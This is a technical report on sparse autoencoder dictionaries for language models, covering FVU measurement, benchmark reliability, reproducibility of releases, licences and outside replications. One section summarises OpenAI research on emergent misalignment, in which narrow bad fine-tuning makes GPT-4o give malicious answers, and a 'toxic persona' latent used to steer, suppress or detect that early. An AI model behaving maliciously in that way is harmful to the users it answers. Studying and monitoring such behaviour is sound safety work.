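A dictionary can pass the FVU check and still miss much of what is in the activations. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, 70–99.9% of the variance was along one direction. The enormous activations that cause this can be nearly the same for any text, so the direction may carry little information about the text's content.

FVU can be split into two parts. If w₁ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

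FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_dominant + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

where FVU_content is the FVU for everything outside that direction. An SAE usually reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, which makes the first term close to zero. This leaves

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

This explains the Qwen-2.5-7B result mentioned at the start of the report. The dominant direction there holds 99.888% of the variance (w₁), so only 112 of every 100,000 units of variance lie elsewhere. The SAE has a total FVU of 0.00037, which means it explains 99.96% of the variance and leaves 37 units unexplained. Nearly all of those 37 units are among the 112, so the FVU outside the dominant direction is about 33%, or about 890 times the total FVU.

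This is an extreme case. Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs themselves on only 5 million tokens, and these SAEs are narrower than those in the large public suites. A bigger training run might leave less unexplained, but the calculation still applies to any dictionary for a model with such a direction.

Users can measure the content error directly by collecting activations, subtracting their average, and finding the direction with the most variance (the first principal component). They then remove that direction from both the activations and the reconstruction errors and recalculate FVU. This is safer than dividing by 1 − w₁, which gives the wrong answer if the dictionary reconstructs that direction badly.

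Content FVU may also be easier to match on different text. For a public Pythia-160M SAE, total FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.119 when the text length increased from 128 to 2,049 tokens. Content FVU changed much less, from 0.194 to 0.178. Someone comparing only total FVU could easily have suspected a loading mistake.

### What released dictionaries score

Delisle and Tan measured both kinds of FVU for 44 released SAEs, and separately for six from Qwen-Scope. The ratio in the table is content FVU divided by total FVU.

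| Suite and models tested | SAEs | Total FVU | Content FVU | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Gemma 2 2B and 9B) | 24 | 0.12–0.29 | 0.13–0.39 | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma 3 1B) | 12 | 0.05–0.26 | 0.11–0.36 | 2.1 |
| Llama Scope (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.44 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI (GPT-2 Small) | 2 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.15–0.18 | 1.03 |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen3-8B), all tokens | 6 | 0.06–1.10 | 0.25–243 | 98.8 |
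| Qwen-Scope, without extreme activations | 6 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.21–0.34 | 1.03 |

For most of these SAEs, the published kind of FVU is a fair guide. Gemma Scope 2 is the main exception among the 44. One of its SAEs, for layer 13, has a total FVU of 0.12 but a content FVU of 0.27. The ratio of content FVU to total FVU depends heavily on the layer, and is only about 1.35 at layer 22. All 12 Gemma Scope 2 SAEs are for the 1B model, so the ratio of 2.1 may not hold for the larger Gemma 3 models that most people would want to study.

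The ratio is nearly constant for SAEs at the same layer of the same model, so total FVU ranks those correctly, but it can misrank SAEs from different layers. In Gemma 2 9B, one SAE at layer 21 has a lower total FVU than one at layer 9 (0.18 versus 0.23) but a higher content FVU (0.28 versus 0.24). The layer 9 SAE is therefore the better of the two, even though it uses fewer latents per token.

The OpenAI figures are for normalised activations, which those SAEs take as input. The ratio for the same GPT-2 dictionary is 10.9 on the original activations. A published FVU therefore needs a note on whether it was computed on normalised or original activations.

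The results for Qwen-Scope depend mostly on which tokens were in the test. The Qwen team filtered out extremely large activations during training, but *Qwen-Scope* does not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan removed activations more than five times the median size, about 0.8% of them. At layer 7, this reduced the total FVU of one SAE from 1.02, which is worse than always guessing the average, to 0.24.

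Including extreme tokens improved the total FVU of another SAE at layer 18 from 0.33 to 0.23, but worsened its content FVU from 0.34 to 20.8. Someone who checked only the total would have missed this. The cutoff for extreme tokens also matters, because at layer 30 a limit of 20 times the median removed no tokens. Until the Qwen team publishes its cutoff, five times the median is a reasonable starting point.

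### Comparing dictionaries with SAEBench

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are useful. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test usefulness more directly. Its eight metrics cover reconstruction, interpretability, detecting known concepts and separating one concept from another. According to the software's page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it works with any SAELens dictionary and with other SAEs that have encoding and decoding functions.

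Published SAEs often differ in training data, width and L0 all at once, so a better score for one of them is weak evidence that its design is better. The SAEBench suite contains more than 200 SAEs trained for the benchmark with the same library and standardised settings. They cover seven designs at three widths and six sparsity levels, for one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

The training recipe can still change the result. In the first version of the benchmark, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) described in a blog post also called *SAEBench*, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. (Absorption is a failure in which a general latent stays off because a more specific one has taken over part of its function.) After the team improved their training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The team thinks the original result came from many latents that were never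 active.

The final version's main finding was that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific latents in nested groups, did best on five of the eight metrics but slightly worse on reconstruction. The usual scores would not have shown that advantage.

The most detailed criticism comes from Chanin, a co-author of the benchmark, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin ran six of the benchmark's tests five times each on a single Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The spread in scores shows how far apart two SAEs must score before a single run of each can reliably separate them. The table gives Chanin's figures for the original metrics that the audit covered.

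| Metric | What it tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can identify a concept, such as a profession | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent has gaps, such as a "starts with S" latent that misses the word "short" | – | – |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's label to predict where it is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
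| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place | – | – |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not its language | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing gender latents helps a classifier that has confused gender with profession | 0.174 (10 latents) | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one category harms only that category's classifier | 0.094 (50 latents) | 0.083 |
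| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact | – | – |

TPP is the noisiest metric in the table, and two TPP scores must differ by almost as much as the score itself before the difference is reliable. A more basic problem is that both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on when the tests removed 500 latents, as though training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also tested SCR on artificial data with known features, where a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

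This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they did best. The RAVEL and absorption results are less affected, because RAVEL's overall score was very stable in the audit and the audit did not cover absorption.

Small differences between similar SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On only seven of 34 scores could differences between the variants be confidently distinguished from chance, and four of those were ordinary reconstruction measures. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. The abstract of *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also calls benchmarks based on language models too noisy to compare designs, but Chanin co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent support.

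The most reliable metric was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It can also help check that a dictionary has loaded correctly. Chanin's SAE, with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, scored 0.800 when the classifier used five latents, and the smallest reliable difference was 0.008. A user who loads the same SAE and gets 0.75 has probably made a mistake.

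In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) question whether high scores mean much. They trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, or with decoder directions kept close to their random starting points. These partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

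The version that stays close to its starting values is less random than it sounds, because its directions need a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with those values. A direction that meets this requirement can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting value, far more than would be expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The same paper's test on artificial data avoids this problem, because the true features are known. In its more realistic setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. Real activations may be easier or harder than this, but an SAE with a good FVU could plausibly lack latents for many rare concepts. Finding no latent for a rare behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent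 it.

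## Publishing a dictionary that others can reproduce

Most of the checks in the previous section rely on something from the publisher, such as an L0, an accuracy score or a few example texts. How much a publisher needs to provide depends on what other people want to do with the dictionary. Most will only run it on their own text. Some will want to reproduce the experiments in the accompanying paper, and a few will want to retrain the dictionary from scratch.

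### What each aim requires

To use a dictionary, people need the weights, the settings for running it correctly, and a licence that permits their intended use. Latent labels save them a lot of work. A test case also helps, but publishers sometimes provide only part of one. The *Qwen-Scope* card for Qwen3.5-27B has complete sample code that runs the model on "The capital of France is" and prints the latents active on the last token, but it doesn't include the expected output. Adding those 50 latent numbers and their strengths would complete the test case.

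Rerunning a paper's experiments also requires pinned revisions of the dictionary and everything else they use. Li's code pins every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library. Pinning stops working if a publisher deletes a repository, so the less common files are worth copying.

Published scores need versions as well. Better training reversed SAEBench's early finding about ReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues kept the December 2024 results on Neuronpedia as a separate release beside the new ones, so readers can still look up the numbers behind the original post.

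Researchers who want to train a dictionary of similar quality need the training data, the settings and preferably the code. They also need the random seeds and the order of the data if they want to reproduce the same latents, though small differences in arithmetic between GPUs can still make two runs diverge.

Li's appendix shows how much detail others need to reproduce a dictionary. Li trained eight pairs of SAEs on Pythia-70M, each on about 200 million activations from a public copy of the Pile, a large text collection. The appendix gives the order of the files, the rule for skipping documents (anything under 16 characters), the sequence length, the dropped first position and the PyTorch version. Each run has one seed for its initial weights and another for shuffling the data. Two of the runs start from the same weights and differ only in data order, so others can separate the effect of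 data order from that of the initial weights.

Even so, nobody could exactly reproduce one of these runs by training it alone, because Li trained all eight together with a shared weight on an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents (ones that have stopped activating). At the last checkpoint for layer 3, the eight runs had seven dead latents in total and at most two in any one run, so the weight was 7 / (8 × 2), or about 0.44. The run with two dead latents would have a weight of 2 / (1 × 2), or 1, if it were trained by itself. The effect is probably tiny, because the term was off at the first 12 of the 14 checkpoints.

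Hardware can also change the training recipe. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied how pruning a model by setting some of its weights to zero affects SAE latents. Their batch size was between 2,048 and 4,096 depending on the GPU, so someone who runs their notebook on a different machine may train a different dictionary without changing any setting.

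Publishers can help others check a retrained dictionary by reporting the spread of results across several runs. On a fresh sample, Li's eight SAEs for layer 3 had FVUs between 0.1128 and 0.1131. Anyone who follows the recipe and gets 0.12 has probably changed something. Intermediate checkpoints can then help them find when the new run diverged from the original.

### How five releases compare

The table draws on each release's main description, which may be a card, a paper or an announcement. A dash means the item is missing from that description, though it may appear elsewhere, such as in a settings file or the licence tag above a card.

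| Item | Needed for | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Llama Scope | EleutherAI, Pythia-70M | SAEBench suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settings | Use, retraining | L0 in a file for each SAE | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, standardised |
| Latent labels | Use | Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia, some layers | Neuronpedia | – | – |
| Licence | Use | – | Own terms | – | MIT | – |
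| Evaluation results | Rerunning | – | For applications | Yes | – | Eight metrics |
| Training data | Retraining | – | In-house, undisclosed | SlimPajama | The Pile | In the paper |
| Training code | Retraining | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seed and data order | Retraining | – | – | – | – | – |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Retraining | – | – | – | – | For two designs |

All five are usable, but none of the descriptions gives enough detail to retrain the exact dictionary. Llama Scope comes closest. Its dictionaries were trained on SlimPajama, a public collection, with its proportions of web pages, books, code and papers unchanged. The paper gives the learning rate and its schedule, the numerical precision, the tokens left out and every change made to the weights after training, and the training code is public. SAEBench is the strongest on evaluation, and its checkpoints for TopK and ReLU SAEs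 on Gemma 2 2B let researchers study how dictionaries change during training.

Outsiders can use Qwen-Scope but cannot retrain it, even approximately, because the Qwen team trained it on samples of its own pretraining data and the training section of *Qwen-Scope* gives no token count. There is a reasonable case for using this data, since a base model's own pretraining text is probably the best source of typical activations, but companies rarely publish that text. He and colleagues also list the data behind the first Gemma Scope as proprietary.

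Undisclosed training data also affects people who don't want to retrain the dictionary. If no latent responds to a rare medical term, they can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or it hardly ever appeared in the training text. They also can't measure FVU on text like the training text, which makes loading mistakes harder to spot. The Qwen team could solve much of this by describing the data's rough composition and reporting the dictionary's accuracy on a public dataset, without releasing the data itself.

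### Gaps in the Pythia releases

Li's study used four public sets of SAEs for small Pythia models and listed the training budget and licence of each. The "deduped" model is a version of Pythia-70M trained on text with duplicates removed.

| Publisher | Model | Selection rule | Training budget | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Pythia-70M | TopK, k = 16 | 8.2 billion tokens | MIT |
| EleutherAI | Pythia-160M | TopK, k = 32 | 8.2 billion tokens | MIT |
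| EleutherAI | Pythia-70M-deduped | TopK, k = 16 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Samuel Marks | Pythia-70M-deduped | ReLU | 2 billion tokens | MIT |

EleutherAI last changed the third repository ten days after the first two, and the missing details look like an oversight, but they still matter. At layer 4, Li measured an FVU of 0.164 for the deduped SAE and 0.148 for the one on ordinary Pythia-70M. The difference could come from the models or from a smaller training budget, and readers can't tell which from the repository.

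Marks's training budget is easy to confirm because two sources give it. The library's documentation lists 2 billion tokens, and the settings file specifies 120,000 steps of 16,384 activations each, or about 1.97 billion activations.

Naming the dataset may not be enough to make a dictionary reproducible. EleutherAI trained on the Pile, but the public copy that Li used, *Pile Uncopyrighted*, leaves out five of its parts, including Books3 and OpenSubtitles. Retraining on that copy would use somewhat different text, even with the same token count. Publishers can avoid this confusion by giving the dataset's address and revision as well as its name.

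### Dictionaries available on request

The pruning study's availability statement first describes all the code, data and "trained SAE artifacts" as public, but later offers the pretrained SAEs and saved activations on request because they take up 50 GB. The public repository has result tables, figures and a notebook that reruns every experiment. Readers can check the averages, but to look at any of the latents behind them, they would need to contact the researchers or train new SAEs. New SAEs may not help, since Borobia and colleagues warn that a different seed could change which latents count as fragile.

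The SAEs probably make up a fairly small part of the 50 GB. The team trained 80 of them, with between 9,216 and 18,432 latents each. They would take up about 14 GB at 32-bit precision, and most of the rest is probably saved activations, which users can regenerate by running the models. GitHub is poorly suited to hosting 14 GB of weights, but Hugging Face already hosts much larger sets. Uploading only the SAEs would have made the statement true as most readers will understand it.

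### Is there a public second seed?

Li trained new SAEs because "no public release offers a second training seed". Researchers need one to see which latents a recipe finds reliably.

Taken literally, the remark is probably wrong. In *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, the Hugging Face user seonglae lists six SAEs for the residual stream just before layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, all with 18,432 latents and a k of 64. Their names differ only in the dataset (one of three) and a number, either 42 or 49. The number is very likely the seed, since 42 is a popular seed, but the description has no explanation of it. Even if it is the seed, users can't tell whether it controls the initial weights, the data order or both.

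These SAEs would not have been much use to Li, whose experiments needed dictionaries at two neighbouring layers. Borobia and colleagues trained three to five seeds for each condition but offer those SAEs only on request. Li's remark seems to hold for the Pythia sets in the table above, and none of the large suites is advertised as including a second seed.

Training all eight of Li's runs took 20.8 hours on an Nvidia A100, or 2.6 hours per run, so the cost of compute doesn't explain the gap for small models. Repeating a suite the size of Gemma Scope would be very expensive, but its publisher could train a second seed for one or two layers and label it clearly.

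### What the licence allows

MIT and CC-BY are permissive licences. Under either one, people can modify the dictionary, host it on a website or build a commercial product on it. MIT was written for software and requires copies to include the copyright notice and the licence text. CC-BY is more common for data and written work, and requires users to credit the creator, link to the licence and indicate any changes.

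A file without a licence is more restricted than one with a permissive licence. By default, copyright owners keep their rights, so users have no clear permission to modify or redistribute the file, even if anyone can download it. Whether and how far copyright covers trained weights is unsettled. A researcher who runs EleutherAI's unlicensed SAEs takes very little risk, but uploading a converted copy is harder to justify, and a company may decide not to use the files. The publisher can fix this by adding one line to the repository naming a licence.

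The language model's terms can also apply to the dictionary. Goodfire left the licence for its Llama SAEs out of the announcement, but according to its card, anyone who uses the 70B SAE agrees to Meta's Llama 3.3 Community License. Goodfire requires the Llama 3.1 version for the 8B SAE.

These terms permit most research but are more restrictive than the MIT licence. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, rules out any use that breaks the law or Meta's Acceptable Use Policy. It also puts languages other than the eight supported ones out of scope, though developers may fine-tune the model for others if they follow the licence. It is unclear how this applies to someone who uses the SAE to study how the model represents Korean.

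Goodfire removed "toxic features" before releasing the 70B SAE, which will matter more to some safety researchers than the licence. It invites safety researchers who want the features to get in touch, but the card doesn't list them or give their number. Someone who searches the public file for latents behind abusive replies and finds none could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

Qwen-Scope has the most restrictive terms of these releases. Its licence tag is "other", with the name "qwen" and a link to a separate file. A licence with a similar name, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), allows free use and modification but requires separate permission for commercial products with over 100 million monthly users. Anyone who uses the licensed material to train or improve a model they distribute must also display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". If Qwen-Scope's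 file has the same terms, they will hardly affect academic work.

The *Qwen-Scope* cards add a much broader restriction. They prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" and generating or spreading harmful content, such as violent or discriminatory text. Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses authorisation, and the project owner has the final say on what the rules mean.

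Read literally, the first rule could bar a company from using an SAE to stop its chatbot from mixing languages, although the Qwen team demonstrates this use in its paper. The wording is also unclear about whether scientific research is exempt from the second rule. A safety researcher who plans to steer a model towards violent replies, for example to test a filter, would be wise to ask first.

### Storage, documentation and upkeep

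You can estimate the size of a suite from the dimensions of its SAEs. For an SAE with activations of size d and m latents, the two matrices take up about 8 × d × m bytes at 32-bit precision (4 bytes per number), and the biases add almost nothing. Goodfire's 70B SAE has a d of 8,192 and an m of 65,536, which gives 4.29 GB. The file on Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* page is 4.3 GB.

For Qwen3.5-27B, d is 5,120 and m is 81,920:

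8 × 5,120 × 81,920 ≈ 3.36 GB per layer

3.36 GB × 64 layers ≈ 215 GB

Qwen-Scope covers the 27B model at two sparsity levels. The set of SAEs for each level has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model, and the two sets together take up 430 GB. By the same calculation, all 544 SAEs in the suite take up about 1 terabyte, or half that at 16-bit precision.

Splitting the suite into one file per layer, as the Qwen team did, lets most users download only 3.4 GB. Intermediate checkpoints are a bigger problem, because saving 14 for every layer, as Li did for two layers of a small model, would increase the total from 215 GB to 3 terabytes. Keeping a few checkpoints for one or two layers is a sensible compromise.

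Documentation takes much less work, because most of the information is already in the training script. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* describes an SAE that took about four hours to train on one consumer GPU. It lists the dataset, number of tokens, context length, both batch sizes, learning rate, sparsity penalty and hardware, which is more than several far more expensive releases provide.

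Someone also has to keep the information up to date. McDougall and colleagues' card for Gemma 3 4B still has the placeholder "Paper link here" where the citation should be. Labels can need longer upkeep if the publisher offers them only through its own service. Goodfire's card directs users to the company's software kit for labels. Neuronpedia has since generated its own, but they vary in quality. Its label for latent 45033 is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", four words with no obvious connection. A plain file of labels next to the weights would have kept the originals available whatever happened to the service.

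New models create the most work, because each needs its own SAEs. One set for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, covers all 64 layers. As part of a project to train a draft model, its creator trained each SAE on 110 million tokens of code, so the SAEs may be a poor guide to how Qwen3.8-27B handles ordinary conversation. But the release also includes checkpoints from an earlier stage of training, which work better on the model's thinking text, and every file stores the input scale.

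## Working from results whose dictionaries are private

Anthropic and OpenAI trained the dictionaries below on their own models and kept them private. Outsiders therefore can't run them on their own text, which even an incomplete release would allow.

| Model | Private dictionary | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic, May 2024) | Three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, middle layer | Paper, browsable example texts |
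| GPT-4 (OpenAI, June 2024) | SAE with 16 million latents, five-sixths of the way through the model | Paper, training code, SAEs for GPT-2 Small, online viewer that includes GPT-4 latents |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic, March 2025) | Cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents | Papers, interactive graphs, later a code library for open models |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, June 2025) | SAE with 2.1 million latents, middle layer | Paper, prompts, data-processing details |

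### What readers can check

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of its three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explains at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 active latents per token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, which leaves around 12 million in use. The paper omits the model's size and the units on some plots, for safety and competitive reasons.

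Readers can open a page of example texts for each latent that the paper discusses. The most famous, number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE, activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic also let the public chat with a version of the model steered with this latent, but users couldn't choose another latent or change the steering strength.

Example texts can make a feature's label look more accurate than it is. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Someone who read only the examples might label it "the word stop", and every example would fit. The mistake appears only on new text such as "the bus stop", where the feature is inactive, and outsiders can't test new text on a private dictionary.

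Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 is easier to assess than Anthropic's because they released the training code along with OpenAI's GPT-2 Small SAEs, so anyone can check that the training method works on the small model. Readers still have to trust the results for GPT-4. One of these is that when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance by the usual loss-recovered measure, yet predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

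The paper also gives a formula for the error of its GPT-4 SAEs, where n is the number of latents and k the number active per token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For 16 million latents with 128 active, the two terms are about 0.055 and 0.177, so the SAE should leave about 23% of the variance unexplained. The second term, which is about three-quarters of that error, doesn't depend on n, the number of latents, so adding more latents would not reduce it. Outsiders can fit the same kind of curve to an open model and see whether it has a similar floor, but they can't check the GPT-4 numbers.

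Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku used attribution graphs. In one well-known example, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before starting the second line. Readers can explore the published graphs but can't make one for their own prompts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the example with a different method on Claude Opus 4.6 and again found signs of a planned "rabbit". They could change the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This makes the original finding more credible, although Anthropic did both studies on closed models.

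### OpenAI's persona latents

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, examines what changes inside GPT-4o when it develops emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes an SAE trained on activations from GPT-4o's base model, using part of its private pretraining data. The researchers ran the chat model on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned, and ranked all 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, typically active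 on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

This latent could serve as an early warning of misalignment, which is the most important result for safety. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

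Outsiders can study the behaviour without the SAE, and an outside group discovered the behaviour by fine-tuning GPT-4o. They can also get the kinds of text that OpenAI used to interpret the latents, because OpenAI chose public collections for this step. But they can't see which latents are active on those texts, so they have to trust OpenAI's report of the early-warning result.

OpenAI has continued this research. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports on latents that become less active after the bad fine-tuning. Strengthening several of them re-aligned the model, but weakening them often did little to misalign a normal model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explores another way to choose which latents to test.

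### Why the weights would not be enough

Even if OpenAI released the GPT-4o SAE, outsiders could not use its encoder, which needs activation vectors that only someone running GPT-4o can produce. Commercial services return text, not activations.

The file by itself would settle very little. Wang and colleagues report that the decoder directions of their ten latents are more alike than those of random latents, and anyone with the decoder could confirm that. Nobody could use it to check what a latent responds to, how accurate the SAE is, or whether steering works. (The file would also reveal the width of the model's residual stream, which a company may want to keep secret.)

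The lab could publish activations for a fixed set of public texts along with the weights. If each vector has 8,192 entries, a million tokens take up about 16 GB at 16-bit precision. With that much data, readers can recompute L0 and FVU and look for texts where a label fails, but they can't test new prompts or steer the model.

A query service would be more flexible. Users would send text and get back the active latents, and perhaps choose a latent and a steering strength, while the lab kept the weights of both the model and the dictionary. Usage limits would matter a great deal. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE has at most 300 active latents per token and about 12 million in use, so an average latent is active on roughly one token in 40,000. Neuronpedia's service for Anthropic's newer interpretability method, described below, allows 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, according to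 Lin and Chanin. At that rate, a user sending ordinary text would wait about 21 hours to see an average latent activate once.

Someone could still test a label on a few well-chosen sentences, but they would need to search millions of tokens to find out what else activates the latent. They would also have to trust that the service was running the model in the paper, which they could partly check by comparing its outputs with the published examples.

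### Repeating the first dictionary paper

Since labs offer neither kind of access, outsiders have mostly tried to reproduce the findings on open models. Nanda (2023) made the first notable attempt after Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their 2023 paper on a one-layer model. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, he trained two SAEs on a public one-layer model and released them with rough training code.

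Nanda's SAE had 16,384 latents for a model with 2,048 MLP neurons, while the SAE in Anthropic's main run had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, so both had eight latents per neuron. Nanda trained on 2 billion tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU, whereas Anthropic had used 8 billion tokens.

The main claim held up. Six of the first eight ordinary latents Nanda looked at seemed interpretable, and the reconstruction recovered 92% of the model's loss. Nanda acknowledges that eight latents is a tiny sample, but it was enough to show that the method didn't work only on Anthropic's model.

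About 60% of Nanda's latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with 7% in Anthropic's main SAE. The gap may be because Nanda used a simpler way of reviving inactive latents, or because a bug in the code let the lengths of the decoder directions drift. Anthropic had also seen many rarely active latents in its very wide SAEs, so the larger size of Nanda's dictionary could be part of the reason too. Running Nanda's code on Anthropic's activations would have helped to separate these causes, but that wasn't possible.

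The replication also produced a new finding, that almost all the rarely active latents had nearly the same encoder direction. Of these latents, 97.5% had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their average. A second training seed produced nearly the same average direction. Anthropic's researchers discussed this observation in a short note on dying latents in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal.

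Other people could build on Nanda's work straight away, without training anything, because the weights were public. One reader plotted several properties of the rare latents and argued that they were slowly dying, an explanation Nanda found persuasive. Another measured the angles between the common latents' decoder directions and found them less orthogonal than random ones.

### A replication that repeated an error

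In 2024 Anthropic introduced crosscoders as a way to compare two models. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version gives each latent one decoder direction per model. If the base model's direction is close to zero in length, the latent seems to represent something that exists only in the chat model. Anthropic found that latents fell into shared, base-only and chat-only groups.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found the same three groups, with about 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only. They couldn't explain the imbalance, partly because they didn't know what data Anthropic had used. The crosscoder was also fairly rough, explaining about 77% of the variance. Putting its reconstruction into either model raised the prediction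 loss by 0.45 to 0.49, several times the rise from a typical SAE.

*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was a second replication on the same two models. It reported highly interpretable latents specific to the chat model. By the end of 2024, two crosscoders trained outside Anthropic seemed to support the company's result.

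Many of the chat-only latents turned out to be products of the training objective. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the sparsity penalty, which for a latent of strength f is proportional to

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where d_base and d_chat are its two decoder directions. This penalty can go wrong in two ways.

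The first problem is that the sparsity penalty can erase a weak contribution completely. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's. If the crosscoder contributes c where the true amount is a, the loss is (a − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat contribution shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and the base contribution from 0.1 to 0. The latent then looks specific to the chat model, although the base model has the concept too.

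The penalty can also split one shared concept into two latents. A shared latent with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with strength 1 and one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose directions matched exactly.

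To tell real chat-only latents from false ones, they measured how much of each latent's chat direction was present in the base model's reconstruction and reconstruction error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in their own crosscoder failed this test. They saw similar effects in Kissane's crosscoder and in Llama 3 models.

BatchTopK largely fixed the problem. It limits the number of active latents, so splitting a concept between two latents uses two places instead of one, and it doesn't directly penalize the lengths of the directions. The chat-only latents that remained included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

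### Circuit tracing on open models

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme developed it with Decode. At launch it supported Gemma 2 2B, using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders, and Llama 3.2 1B.

The library runs a prompt through the model, using transcoders in place of the MLPs. It adds whatever a transcoder fails to predict to the graph as an error node. It holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. With those fixed, each latent's direct effect on a later latent is its strength multiplied by a constant, so the library can calculate all the effects and keep only the important ones. Researchers can then test the graph by changing latents in the real model.

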